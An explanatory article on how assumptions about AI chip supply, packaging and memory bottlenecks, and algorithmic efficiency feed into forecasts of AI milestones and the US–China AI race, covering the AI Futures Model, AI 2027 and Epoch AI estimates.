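# How assumptions about chip supply and algorithmic efficiency change forecasts of the AI race

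## The quantities behind an AI race forecast

A forecast of the AI race estimates when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability, and whether developers in the United States or China will get there first. Forecasters usually base this estimate on computing power. Training an AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, which run on specialised chips that only a few companies can make. Developers also keep finding training methods that get more ability out of the same hardware. A forecaster therefore needs a figure for the supply of chips, a figure for the improvement in methods, and a rule that turns them into a date.

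The hardware side of a forecast is usually called compute, meaning the amount of calculation available for training, running or experimenting with AI models. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) consider the growth of compute much easier to predict than the ability that a given amount of compute will produce, because compute has grown fairly steadily for a decade or longer.

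### From the factory to the data centre

AI chips begin in a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. The most advanced chips need EUV lithography, which patterns circuits with extreme-ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines for it. Each wafer yields multiple logic dies, the pieces that do the calculating. To make an AI accelerator, a manufacturer joins logic dies to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory chips that keep the logic supplied with data. This separate manufacturing step, called advanced packaging, places the dies and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates the logic and does the packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the memory.

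An accelerator needs all of these inputs, so the scarcest one caps output. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers took more than 90 per cent of the world's HBM and of TSMC's advanced packaging, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic dies, so extra logic wafers alone would have added few AI chips that year. Fabs make the logic dies roughly 16 weeks before a finished chip ships, and packaging happens about 8 weeks before, so if a fab stopped work today, deliveries would not be affected for almost four months.

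Chips differ greatly in speed, so a plain count of them is useless for comparing countries or years. Forecasters instead convert chip counts into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the processing performance of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the Siyuan 590, from the Chinese designer Cambricon, at 0.26 H100-equivalents, so almost four of them equal one H100.

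*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) measures performance slightly differently, multiplying operations by the number of bits in each. The two measures give much the same ratios in most cases, since a chip usually performs twice as many operations when each has half the bits. The paper, a supplement to the rapid-progress scenario *AI 2027*, projects that in 2027 manufacturers will produce chips with the total area of 25 million H100s. It expects each unit of area to do 2.4 times the work of the H100's, which brings the year's output to 60 million H100-equivalents.

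The unit measures a chip's theoretical peak speed but leaves out memory. By Dean's figures, Nvidia's H200 has the same processing performance as the H100 but 1.3 times the memory bandwidth, the rate at which data reaches the processor. Bandwidth largely determines how fast a trained model can produce text, so Dean switches to a bandwidth unit when estimating how many copies of an AI a company could run.

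Epoch AI estimates that the chip designers it covers sold more than 10 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and about 20 million in total by the end of that year, so around half of the stock was less than a year old. It also estimates that the new capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If production stopped, existing chips would keep working, so compute would not fall, but it would miss its expected growth. If the stock would otherwise have doubled in a year, a year without new chips would leave the world with half the compute it expected. Sales figures also run somewhat ahead of usable compute, because chips have to be installed and supplied with power before they can be used.

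### What developers do with it

A compute share is the fraction of the world's AI computing capacity that a country or project can use. Companies own a country's chips and often rent them out, as Microsoft does to OpenAI, so a forecaster has to track who uses the chips as well as who owns them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates OpenAI's share at around 10 to 15 per cent of operational capacity at the end of 2025. The combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta is probably still less than half.

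Each developer then divides its compute among training models, running experiments, serving users and producing artificial training data. Training compute is the number of calculations used to produce a given model, and it can be worked out from the hardware. An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. A cluster of 100,000 of them, running at 30 per cent of capacity for four months (about 10 million seconds), performs roughly 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which is Dean's estimate for a large OpenAI training run of 2024. Experiment compute is the number of calculations used to test research ideas, most of which never reach a product.

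The size of each portion is disputed. Dean estimates that 40 per cent of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to training runs, 33 per cent to outside users and 4 per cent to experiments, and forecasts that experiments will take 35 per cent of a leading company's compute by the end of 2027. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, however, most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 already went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. Epoch AI also found that final training runs were a small share of research and development compute spending at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. Some of the gap may come from definitions, since Dean's "training runs" can include attempts that never became a final model. Dean also calls the split a best guess, so Epoch AI's figures deserve more weight.

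Chip supply can affect a forecast in two ways. A developer short of chips has to train smaller models, and it also has to run fewer experiments, which may slow its discovery of better methods.

### Effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets per unit of training compute, relative to a base year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency:

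E = C × A

where C is training compute and A equals 1 in the base year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains why the product is useful. Suppose a new method reaches a given level of ability with a quarter of the compute that the old method needed. A developer who keeps its budget fixed and adopts the new method can now build a model that would have taken four times the budget before. For the purpose of predicting ability, it is as if the developer owned four times as many chips. Better training data counts towards A in the same way as better algorithms, and may account for much of the gain.

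The formula simplifies by applying one value of A to training runs of all sizes, but Epoch AI warns that some innovations save proportionally more compute in larger runs. When that happens, A depends partly on C, so a cut in chip supply lowers both.

If A and C do move separately, their growth rates multiply. Genewein and colleagues break the growth of effective compute into three parts: compute per dollar improves about 1.5-fold a year, investment in hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency grows about 3-fold, although estimates of the efficiency rate vary a good deal. The product is

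1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

which they round down to 10-fold a year. Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum, 0.176 + 0.398 + 0.477 = 1.051, where each unit stands for one factor of ten. A thousandfold increase is three such units and takes 3 ÷ 1.051, or about 2.9 years. Now let investment stay flat, so that its term drops to zero. The sum falls to 0.653 and the same increase takes 4.6 years. Adding logarithms makes it easy to see how much of the total each input supplies. It also makes it easy to overlook the assumption in this example that efficiency goes on growing 3-fold a year while spending on chips, including the chips for experiments, stands still.

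### From effective compute to a date

To get a date, a forecaster picks a milestone, estimates the effective compute it requires, and finds the year in which a developer's effective compute reaches that amount. Earlier forecasts took the requirement from biology. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" based the requirement on the compute needed to train something like a human brain, and converted expected algorithmic progress into an equivalent amount of extra compute. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, instead extrapolates from what AI systems can already do.

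The central milestone in the AI Futures Project's forecast is the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading developer would keep over its human software engineers if it had to give up one or the other. The group first used time horizon to judge when AI would reach this milestone. Time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes the measurements. The forecasters related time horizon to effective compute and guessed how long a horizon an Automated Coder would have. In a 2026 update, they conceded that nobody knows what the right horizon is, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other measures, the revenue of the leading AI company and coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

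Coding uplift can be used to estimate when an Automated Coder will arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, puts present uplift at 2 and the level for an Automated Coder at 20, and expects uplift minus one to double every five months. Uplift minus one therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. This calculation assumes that whatever produced the recent doubling time will continue, including growth in compute, so it cannot show what a chip shortage would do. The group's full model can, because it ties ability to effective compute. It assumes that each tenfold increase in training compute adds a constant number of points to an index of AI capabilities, while research adds further points over time. Slower growth in compute then delays the milestone. The resulting dates also assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible and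 that no government intervenes to slow it.

For milestones beyond coding, the AI Futures Project defines a Superhuman AI Researcher as an AI that can fully automate AI research and development. It defines superintelligence as AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, where "much better" means that the gap between the AI and the best humans is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. The time between milestones depends heavily on whether software-only acceleration occurs, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI software ever faster without more chips.

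Other forecasts are not built around a single milestone. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, investment builds up the stock of effective compute, and that stock determines which labour tasks AI can automate. Automation raises economic output, and part of the extra output is reinvested in AI. Compute in *GATE* therefore depends partly on AI progress, whereas a simpler forecast would treat it as a fixed series.

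### Date and lead

A change in any of these quantities can move the date when anyone first reaches a milestone. It can also move the lead, which is how much sooner one side reaches a given AI capability than the other. News that matters for one of these results can be irrelevant to the other.

In a hypothetical race, two countries each increase their effective compute 10-fold a year. The leader needs 100 times its present effective compute to reach a milestone. The follower has a fifth as much, so it needs 500 times its present amount. The leader reaches the milestone after 24 months and the follower about 8 months later. The table shows the results of three changes to this example.

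| Change | Leader arrives after | Follower arrives after | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | 32 months | 8 months |
| Both sides lose half their compute | 28 months | 36 months | 8 months |
| Only the follower loses half | 24 months | 36 months | 12 months |
| Both grow 4.5-fold a year instead of 10-fold | 37 months | 50 months | 13 months |

When both sides lose half their compute, they reach the milestone almost four months later, but the ratio between them stays at five to one and the lead doesn't change. If only the follower loses compute, the lead grows, but the leader reaches the milestone at the same time as before. If compute grows more slowly on both sides, the ratio stays at five to one, but the lead in months grows because the follower needs longer to make up a fivefold gap. All of this holds only if algorithmic efficiency keeps improving as before. If the loss of compute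 also limits the experiments behind that improvement, the delays get longer.

The ratio of national compute is only a rough guide to the lead in the AI race. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that the compute concentrated in a single project is what counts. In its scenario, China has 15 per cent of the world's compute and gathers 10 per cent into one national effort, while American compute stays scattered among many companies. America's best project therefore has a far smaller advantage over China's than the fivefold advantage between the countries.

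Four assumptions enter this chain at different points. The location of fabs determines how much of the world's output a single event could stop, and TSMC alone accounts for about 90 per cent of advanced logic production. The assumption about supply disruption sets how much of that output stops, for how long, and whose data centres go short of chips. Chinese manufacturing mostly affects the lead, because China would have to rely on it for compute if foreign suppliers cut it off. Algorithmic efficiency multiplies the compute each side has. An improvement that spreads quickly to everyone brings the date forward, and one that a single developer keeps secret also changes the lead.

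## How models and scenarios test an assumption

Any of these assumptions could be wrong. To find out how much that would matter, a forecaster changes the assumption and redoes the forecast. This requires a way to work out how the assumption affects the predicted date. Some methods use an equation, while others rely on the scenario writer's judgement.

### Scenarios and exercises

A scenario follows one possible course of events in detail. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) starts in mid-2025 and includes numerical forecasts in a panel beside the text. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and repeated the process. In the story, AI speeds up software research 1.5-fold by early 2026 and comes close to automating coding in early 2027. China steals the leading American company's model and is then only a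 few months behind. Superintelligence arrives about a year after coding automation. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year for advanced AI, although their median dates were somewhat later.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said in a podcast interview (AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*) that the team did most of the compute forecast early and copied it into the scenario. They could adjust the compute figures afterwards without changing much else. Moving the arrival of superhuman AI to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting, so they made few changes of that kind. *AI 2027* therefore gives compute figures and dates but no formula for deriving one from the other. A reader who expects half as much chip production has to guess how the arrival date would change.

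A scenario can also start from a policy. In *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), which the AI Futures Project calls a recommendation and not a prediction, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The ten-year delay is part of the story, so it isn't an estimate of what a given limit on chips would achieve. The group's research for *Plan A* led it to add a component to its model that can estimate the effect of cutting the compute available for AI development. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a rough estimate that the period of rapid AI self-improvement would come about a year later if, from January 2027, companies capped the share of their compute used to make AI more capable at 15 per cent.

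In a tabletop exercise, people play governments and companies and decide what each does as events unfold. *AI 2027* drew partly on exercises like this. According to the wiki article *AI Futures Project*, the group also runs them on its finished scenarios, with participants from universities, technology companies and public policy. An exercise is useful for choices that no equation covers, such as what a government does when its companies run short of chips. But different players might choose differently, so a single session cannot show how likely any outcome is.

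### Inside the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model has an equation for each link between chips and dates. It starts from two series that the forecasters provide, which project how fast compute and the human research workforce will grow. Both grow more slowly in later years. An assumption about chip supply goes into the compute series, and the model then works through a loop.

1. Human engineers and AI agents together supply an amount of coding labour. The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows.
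2. Coding labour and experiment compute combine into research effort. So does "research taste", which is skill at choosing what to try.
3. Research effort raises algorithmic efficiency, with diminishing returns.
4. Training compute multiplied by the new efficiency gives a higher effective compute, which raises the share of coding tasks that AI can do, and the loop starts again.

The third step decides how quickly research runs into trouble. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, built a simplified version of the model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). In the notation used earlier, where A is algorithmic efficiency, Kwa's version of this step is

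growth rate of A = R ÷ A<sup>β</sup>

where R is research effort and β measures how much harder improvements get as the easy ones run out. Suppose β is 0.5 and efficiency has risen 100-fold. Developers then need 10 times the original research effort just to keep efficiency growing at the original rate. More chips for experiments can supply some of that effort, and so can AI that does the work of engineers.

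In the second step, labour and compute can only partly replace each other. Lifland chose this because otherwise infinite compute would give infinitely fast progress even with a fixed number of researchers, which seemed implausible. Kwa lets them replace each other more freely and argues that the choice makes little difference to the results, because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period.

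By default, the curve in the first step levels off at 105 per cent of coding tasks instead of 100, a number that Kwa finds somewhat arbitrary. The AI Futures Project set the ceiling above 100 because it expects AI to eventually do every important coding task better than humans, and a curve that only approached 100 would always leave some that humans do better. The point at which AI can do every coding task is the Automated Coder.

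Once AI has automated coding, research taste drives the second phase. The model treats taste as a separate skill that improves as AI does, and an AI with better taste than any human gets more out of each experiment. Kwa's version leaves this phase out, so it doesn't forecast how fast AI would improve after coding is automated.

Nothing in the loop changes the number of chips. In the model, better AI doesn't design better hardware or build fabs faster, and the profits from AI don't pay for more data centres. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, thinks that including faster hardware progress would make it quite unlikely that AI takes more than five years to get from the Automated Coder to expert level in every field. Halstead also described the input series as somewhat rough. They are the part of the model that matters most for a question about chips, but they were also among its oldest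 parts. As of August 2026, nobody had updated them since December 2025, even though Halstead had come to expect more investment in AI than they were based on.

### What changed in 2026

While the model still relied on time horizon alone, the forecasters disagreed about how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs. Lifland estimated about 125 years of human work, and Daniel Kokotajlo estimated 3 years. They assumed at the time that the horizon doubled every five and a half months. If that pace stays constant, the difference between their estimates alone moves the forecast date by about two and a half years.

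The August 2026 version added methods based on coding uplift and revenue. For coding uplift, a forecaster enters the present speed-up and its doubling time. These settings fix the shape of the automation curve, and the model then calculates how much effective compute automates everything. In the median case, full automation comes at an uplift of 32, compared with the 20 that Kokotajlo uses in the simpler calculation described earlier. The revenue method relates the leading AI company's revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI ability. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the forecasters guess how much revenue a company with an Automated Coder would have.

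Each forecaster combines the three methods, giving uplift the most weight. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for more confidence. This agreement is weak evidence about chips, though, because all three methods use the same model and compute series, so an error in that series would affect all three dates. The forecasters also admit that they may have unconsciously chosen parameters that confirmed their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simpler uplift calculation before choosing some of the parameters.

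The other main change was to simulate the leading company's training run explicitly. A better algorithm produces a better AI only once the company has trained a model with it, which takes time and chips. The earlier version left out this step. Including it somewhat slowed progress after the Automated Coder and made takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating research to superintelligence, less likely to be very fast.

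### Changing one parameter at a time

The simplest way to test a model is to change one input and hold the rest fixed. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) does this with the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for their own AI research. In the takeoff model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. The delay is longer than a single wait but stays modest because researchers keep using the best model they are already allowed to use.

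The same kind of test can show that an input barely related to chips matters more than the chips do. Kwa reports that one parameter of the AI Futures Model, the doubling difficulty growth factor, can move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. This parameter sets whether each doubling of time horizon is easier or harder than the one before.

A small calculation shows how one number can do this. Suppose the first doubling takes t months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before. Then n doublings take

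t × (1 − r<sup>n</sup>) ÷ (1 − r)

months, or simply t × n if r is 1. Let the first doubling take 5 months, and let an Automated Coder need 15 doublings, enough to get from 5-hour tasks to tasks that would take a person about 80 working years.

| Each doubling takes | Time for 15 doublings |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent less time than the last (r = 0.9) | 3.3 years |
| The same time (r = 1) | 6.3 years |
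| 10 per cent more time than the last (r = 1.1) | 13.2 years |

The AI Futures Model measures doublings against effective compute rather than calendar time, so these dates are not the model's own, but the arithmetic is similar. Raising r from 1 to 1.1 slightly more than doubles the wait. By comparison, stopping all growth in chip investment in the earlier effective compute example made a thousandfold increase take only about 1.6 times as long.

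Data can't settle the value of r yet. Kokotajlo argues that if AI will one day beat humans at tasks of every length, its time horizon must become infinite at some finite date, which requires doublings to get faster. With r at 0.9, infinitely many doublings fit into 50 months. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that every real system has limits, and that AI could outperform all human programmers with a large but finite horizon. Kokotajlo accepted this view as reasonable and pointed out that users can model it by setting r to 1 and lowering the required horizon.

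Measurement doesn't help much either, because METR has few tasks long enough to tell the best models apart. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are more than three and a half doublings apart, or about 16 months of progress at the doubling time Lifland was using in the spring.

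Kwa concludes that time horizon is too poorly defined for a forecast to depend on it this heavily. The 2028 to 2049 range comes from the version that relied on time horizon. The forecasters expect uplift to speed up somewhat too, but they think this affects the date much less, which is one reason they now prefer to use uplift.

### Sampling, filtering and feedback

Changing one parameter shows how far the date can move, but not how likely that move is. To estimate likelihood, forecasters give each parameter a range of plausible values, draw one value from each range and run the model, then repeat this many times. The model's probability that a milestone arrives by a given date is the share of runs that reach it by then. With Kokotajlo's August settings and the uplift method, the AI Futures Project's website gave a 10 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by November 2026, 50 per cent by October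 2027 and 90 per cent by May 2031.

To find out which inputs caused a range like that, a forecaster can fix one parameter at several values in turn while still drawing all the others at random. Kwa did this with his own model and found that the date moved most with the difficulty of further software improvement and the rate at which more capable AI automates more tasks. This method is safer than changing a parameter around a single base case, because the base case might be unusual. But it only varies an input over the range the forecaster chose, so a chip series that is the same in every run will look as if it doesn't matter.

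Forecasters can also discard runs that don't match new evidence. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) did this in November after METR assessed AI research at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. The forecasters took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even under Kokotajlo's settings, the group's most aggressive, the chance of a speed-up that large in November 2026 had been less than 4 per cent.

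Among the runs that did have it, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, the milestone at which AI can fully automate AI research, was February 2027. But these runs came from the edge of the distribution and were unusual in other ways. In them, AI typically had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. When the forecasters also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the dates got later because the acceleration was more gradual.

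In all of these tests, the forecaster chooses how much compute is available. In Epoch AI's economic model *GATE*, compute depends on investment, which responds to how well AI works. If chips become more expensive, the same money buys less compute, automation arrives later, and the economy produces less that investors could put into more chips. A shortage can therefore keep affecting compute after it ends, whereas in the AI Futures Model the forecaster decides how long the effect lasts. Choosing compute by hand could mislead because investment does respond to how well AI works, but an economic model could also mislead because it needs further assumptions about how investors behave.

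### The forecasters' latest dates

In its December 2025 model, the AI Futures Project forecast full coding automation about 3 to 5 years later than in the model behind *AI 2027*. It attributed much of the difference to lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone, called the Automated Coder, was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032.

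By April, Kokotajlo and Lifland had changed direction. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030. They gave four main reasons, none of which involved chip supply: a new version of METR's measurements, strong results from new models, a shorter estimated doubling time for time horizon, and Kokotajlo's decision to lower the required horizon from three years to one.

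In the November update, the most recent, Lifland and colleagues all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027. Since such an AI could also do all of the coding, this puts the Automated Coder in 2027 or earlier. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028. Besides the filtered model, they used several simple extrapolations, including a simplified version of that model. Most of these put the Superhuman AI Researcher between July and December 2027, but one based on employees' reports of how much faster AI made them gave mid-2028.

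The November dates still assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no substantial deliberate slowdown. This no longer quite holds, because Anthropic has committed to the 14-day wait that Gould and Bostock modelled, but a delay of about five weeks is small compared with the other uncertainties. A war that stopped chip deliveries would break the assumption behind the compute series, though it would not be a deliberate slowdown of AI.

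Other forecasters are less convinced. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR only looked at the automation of AI research. Reaching expert ability in every field might also require data from outside AI research that takes a long time to collect. METR's assessment has no evidence on that further step, so the group's estimate for Top-Expert-Dominating AI deserves less confidence than its estimate for the Superhuman AI Researcher.

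### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* contains many numbers that its writers can check against what happened. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) measured each quantity's pace of change as a percentage of its pace in the scenario, so 50 per cent means half as fast. In February they found an overall pace of about 65 per cent. More data had raised this to about 75 per cent by July, and in August the group gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent, depending on which measures it counted and how it averaged them.

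The scenario, published in April 2025, has AI automating coding 21 months later, around the start of 2027. At 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, this would take 28 months, until the summer of 2027. At 60 per cent, it would take 35 months, until early 2028. These dates assume that events follow the scenario's path, only more slowly. Lifland and Kokotajlo themselves doubted that assumption in February, because they expected the growth of training compute and human labour to slow down.

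The choice of measures affects the result. In February, averaging over individual predictions instead of over categories would have given 75 per cent, although the writers thought that method was worse. Their largest error was about public awareness of AI, because the survey they had chosen showed no progress. In the comments on another copy of the August post, the AI Futures Project conceded that it perhaps should have left this measure out, since public awareness doesn't make AI improve faster. Leaving it out would have produced an earlier date.

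The grading provides much less evidence about the race with China. The August update dropped the predictions about compute in late 2025 and didn't grade the compute budget of the leading Chinese company, because too little data exists on that budget. The forecasters still considered 12 per cent a reasonable guess for China's share of compute, but they had no good measurement of it. They counted one clear miss, because they saw no sign that the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects and made compute a priority by mid-2026, as it does in the scenario. The prediction that Chinese models would be about six months behind the best American ones looked roughly right, but one copy of the post puts the gap at 4 months and the other at 7, so even this comparison depends on the measurement.

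Grading a scenario can show whether its trends have continued, but it can't confirm that the scenario has the causes right. If compute grew more slowly than expected and algorithms improved faster, the overall pace could match the forecast even though both assumptions were wrong. Grading also can't test the most important part of *AI 2027*, the rapid improvement after coding automation, until that happens. Similarly, Kwa would like to run his own model on data from before 2026, but AI automated so little research before 2025 that there is hardly anything to compare the model with.

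The November update shows the limits of judging a scenario by its overall pace. In August, the forecasters averaged many kinds of prediction and reported that reality was running behind the scenario. In November, they read METR's estimate as putting AI's effect on the speed of progress 5 months ahead of the scenario, but that figure covers only one effect at one company.

### Inputs that move together

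Testing inputs one at a time works badly when they tend to change together. Suppose compute and algorithmic efficiency each add half an order of magnitude to effective compute every year. A thousandfold increase then takes 3 years. If a chip shortage reduces compute's contribution to 0.35 orders of magnitude, the total falls to 0.85 a year and the increase takes 3.5 years. But if the shortage also leads developers to run fewer experiments, and efficiency's contribution falls to 0.35 as well, the total is 0.7 and the increase takes 4.3 years. Changing only the compute input would miss more than half of the delay.

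Random sampling doesn't fix this if the forecaster draws each value independently. A run with very slow compute growth is then as likely as any other to have fast algorithmic progress, so in many runs one offsets the other, and the resulting range of dates is too narrow. Kwa's model draws its basic assumptions independently.

Tadepalli finds a related problem in how people interpreted METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause of the acceleration, but not faster growth in experiment compute. Using a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, Tadepalli calculates that if experiment compute grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips, so AI assistance and experiment compute probably rise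 together. Crediting AI with nearly all of the acceleration would then overstate its own contribution.

Tadepalli infers this from the company's incentives and has no figures for Anthropic's experiments. Some evidence from OpenAI supports his inference. Researchers there were asked what they would give up to keep using the newest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2, and the median answer was 30 per cent of their team's compute or 40 per cent of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3-fold for each researcher, far below the 7-fold speed-up he used in his earlier explanation of Anthropic's pace. If he is right, recent progress has depended more on chips than the November forecasts suggest, and a shortage would slow it down more.

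### Shocks that the model leaves out

Forecasts often leave out wars, export bans and other sudden events. A scenario writer who always picks the most likely next step will do this without meaning to. Lifland gave AXRP the example of a drastic event with a 3 per cent chance of happening each month. It probably won't happen in any given month, so the story never includes it. But over the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027, it has a 63 per cent chance of happening at least once. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably should have included more events of this kind, though critics could have singled out each one as improbable.

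A mathematical model has the same gap if none of its parameters represents the event. The AI Futures Model can simulate thousands of futures without a blockade of Taiwan in any of them, because its compute series describes only ordinary growth. To include a blockade, a forecaster has to estimate how likely it is, how much compute would be lost, and for how long.

A forecast's median can hide the effect of an unlikely shock. Suppose a forecast has a median of 2030, and we add a 10 per cent chance of an event that delays the milestone by three years. The average date moves by less than four months and the median barely moves, even though the milestone arrives three years late in one future out of ten. A forecast is therefore more useful if it gives one date with the shock, another without it, and the probability of the shock.

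## How fast the supply of AI chips grows

In the compute forecast for *AI 2027*, Dean estimated that the world had AI chips equivalent to 10 million H100s in March 2025 and would have the equivalent of 100 million by the end of 2027, growth of about 2.25 times a year.

### The production forecast behind *AI 2027*

The forecast multiplies two growth rates. Better chips raise the computing power that manufacturers produce each year 1.35-fold, and more chips raise it 1.65-fold:

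1.35 × 1.65 = 2.23

"Better" here means more processing performance per unit of chip area. Dean took the 1.35 from a historical trend measured by Epoch AI and compared it with Nvidia's plans. Nvidia's Rubin chip, due in late 2026, looked likely to perform six times as many operations as an H100 with about 2.4 times the chip area. Performance per unit of area would then be 2.5 times as high after three years, about the same increase as 1.35 times a year would give.

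Dean estimated growth in the number of AI chips from how fast suppliers could expand each main input. TSMC's capacity for CoWoS, its packaging process for AI chips, reportedly grew 2.5-fold from 2023 to 2024, as did production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). After that, TSMC planned to expand packaging 1.6-fold a year, and the memory maker SK Hynix expected demand to grow at a similar rate. Dean thought both industries would instead double their capacity each year, but divided the result by 1.2 because newer packages and taller memory stacks are harder to make. That gives 1.67-fold growth a year, which the forecast rounds to 1.65.

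Both adjustments are judgements. If suppliers had expanded only 1.6-fold a year, with the same allowance for difficulty, the number of chips would have grown 1.33-fold a year and computing output 1.8-fold a year. Annual output would then have risen about 6-fold over three years instead of 11-fold.

In 2023, AI chips used at most 3 per cent of the TSMC production lines that could make them, so Dean thought wafer supply was very unlikely to limit AI chip production in the next three years. But because fab capacity was growing only about 15 per cent a year, Dean expected wafers to become the limit after 2027 and to cut growth in the number of chips from 1.65-fold to around 1.25-fold.

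A simple extension of Dean's figures shows that this change has a large effect. The table starts from the forecast's output of 60 million H100-equivalents in 2027 and continues for three years, assuming chips still improve 1.35-fold a year.

| Yearly growth in the number of chips | Yearly growth in computing output | Output in 2030 | Stock at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.65-fold | 2.23-fold | 660 million | 1,190 million |
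| 1.25-fold | 1.69-fold | 290 million | 660 million |

Annual output rises 11-fold in the first case and 4.8-fold in the second. The total stock of chips differs less between the two cases because it includes chips from earlier years. Even if output stopped growing after 2027, factories would add 60 million H100-equivalents in 2028, increasing the stock by 60 per cent. Slower growth in output therefore takes a few years to fully affect the compute available to developers and the forecast dates.

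### Why output follows the scarcest input

Suppose that in one year the world can package 10 million accelerators, make memory for 12 million and make logic dies for 80 million. It can finish only 10 million accelerators. Making twice as many logic dies wouldn't raise that number. Doubling packaging capacity would add only 2 million, because memory would then run out.

A calculator from a Stanford course turns this idea into a formula, in which the supply of compute grows as fast as the slowest-growing of four inputs: chips, memory, energy and networking. The formula works if every input is already fully used, but it can mislead otherwise, because a slow-growing input doesn't limit supply while there is plenty of it. Wafer capacity grows slowest in Dean's model, but AI started out using so little of it that packaging and memory ran short first.

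How much an input limits AI chip production also depends on who else uses it. HBM and advanced packaging go almost entirely to AI chips, so relieving a shortage requires building more capacity. Advanced logic wafers also go into phones, personal computers and networking equipment. Epoch AI considers wafers a softer limit because AI chip designers can get more of them by outbidding other customers.

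The limit also depends on how much memory each chip uses. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as the H200. If memory output doubles but each chip needs twice as much, manufacturers can make only as many chips as before, although each one may be more powerful.

### What chip designers have sold

Epoch AI's sales estimates make it possible to check the first part of the forecast.

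| | Dean's forecast | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Output in 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 11 million | more than 10 million |
| Stock at the end of 2025 | 18 million | about 20 million |
| Growth of the stock during 2025 | 2.1-fold | about 3-fold |
| Yearly growth of output | 2.2- to 2.4-fold | about 2.5-fold since 2024 |

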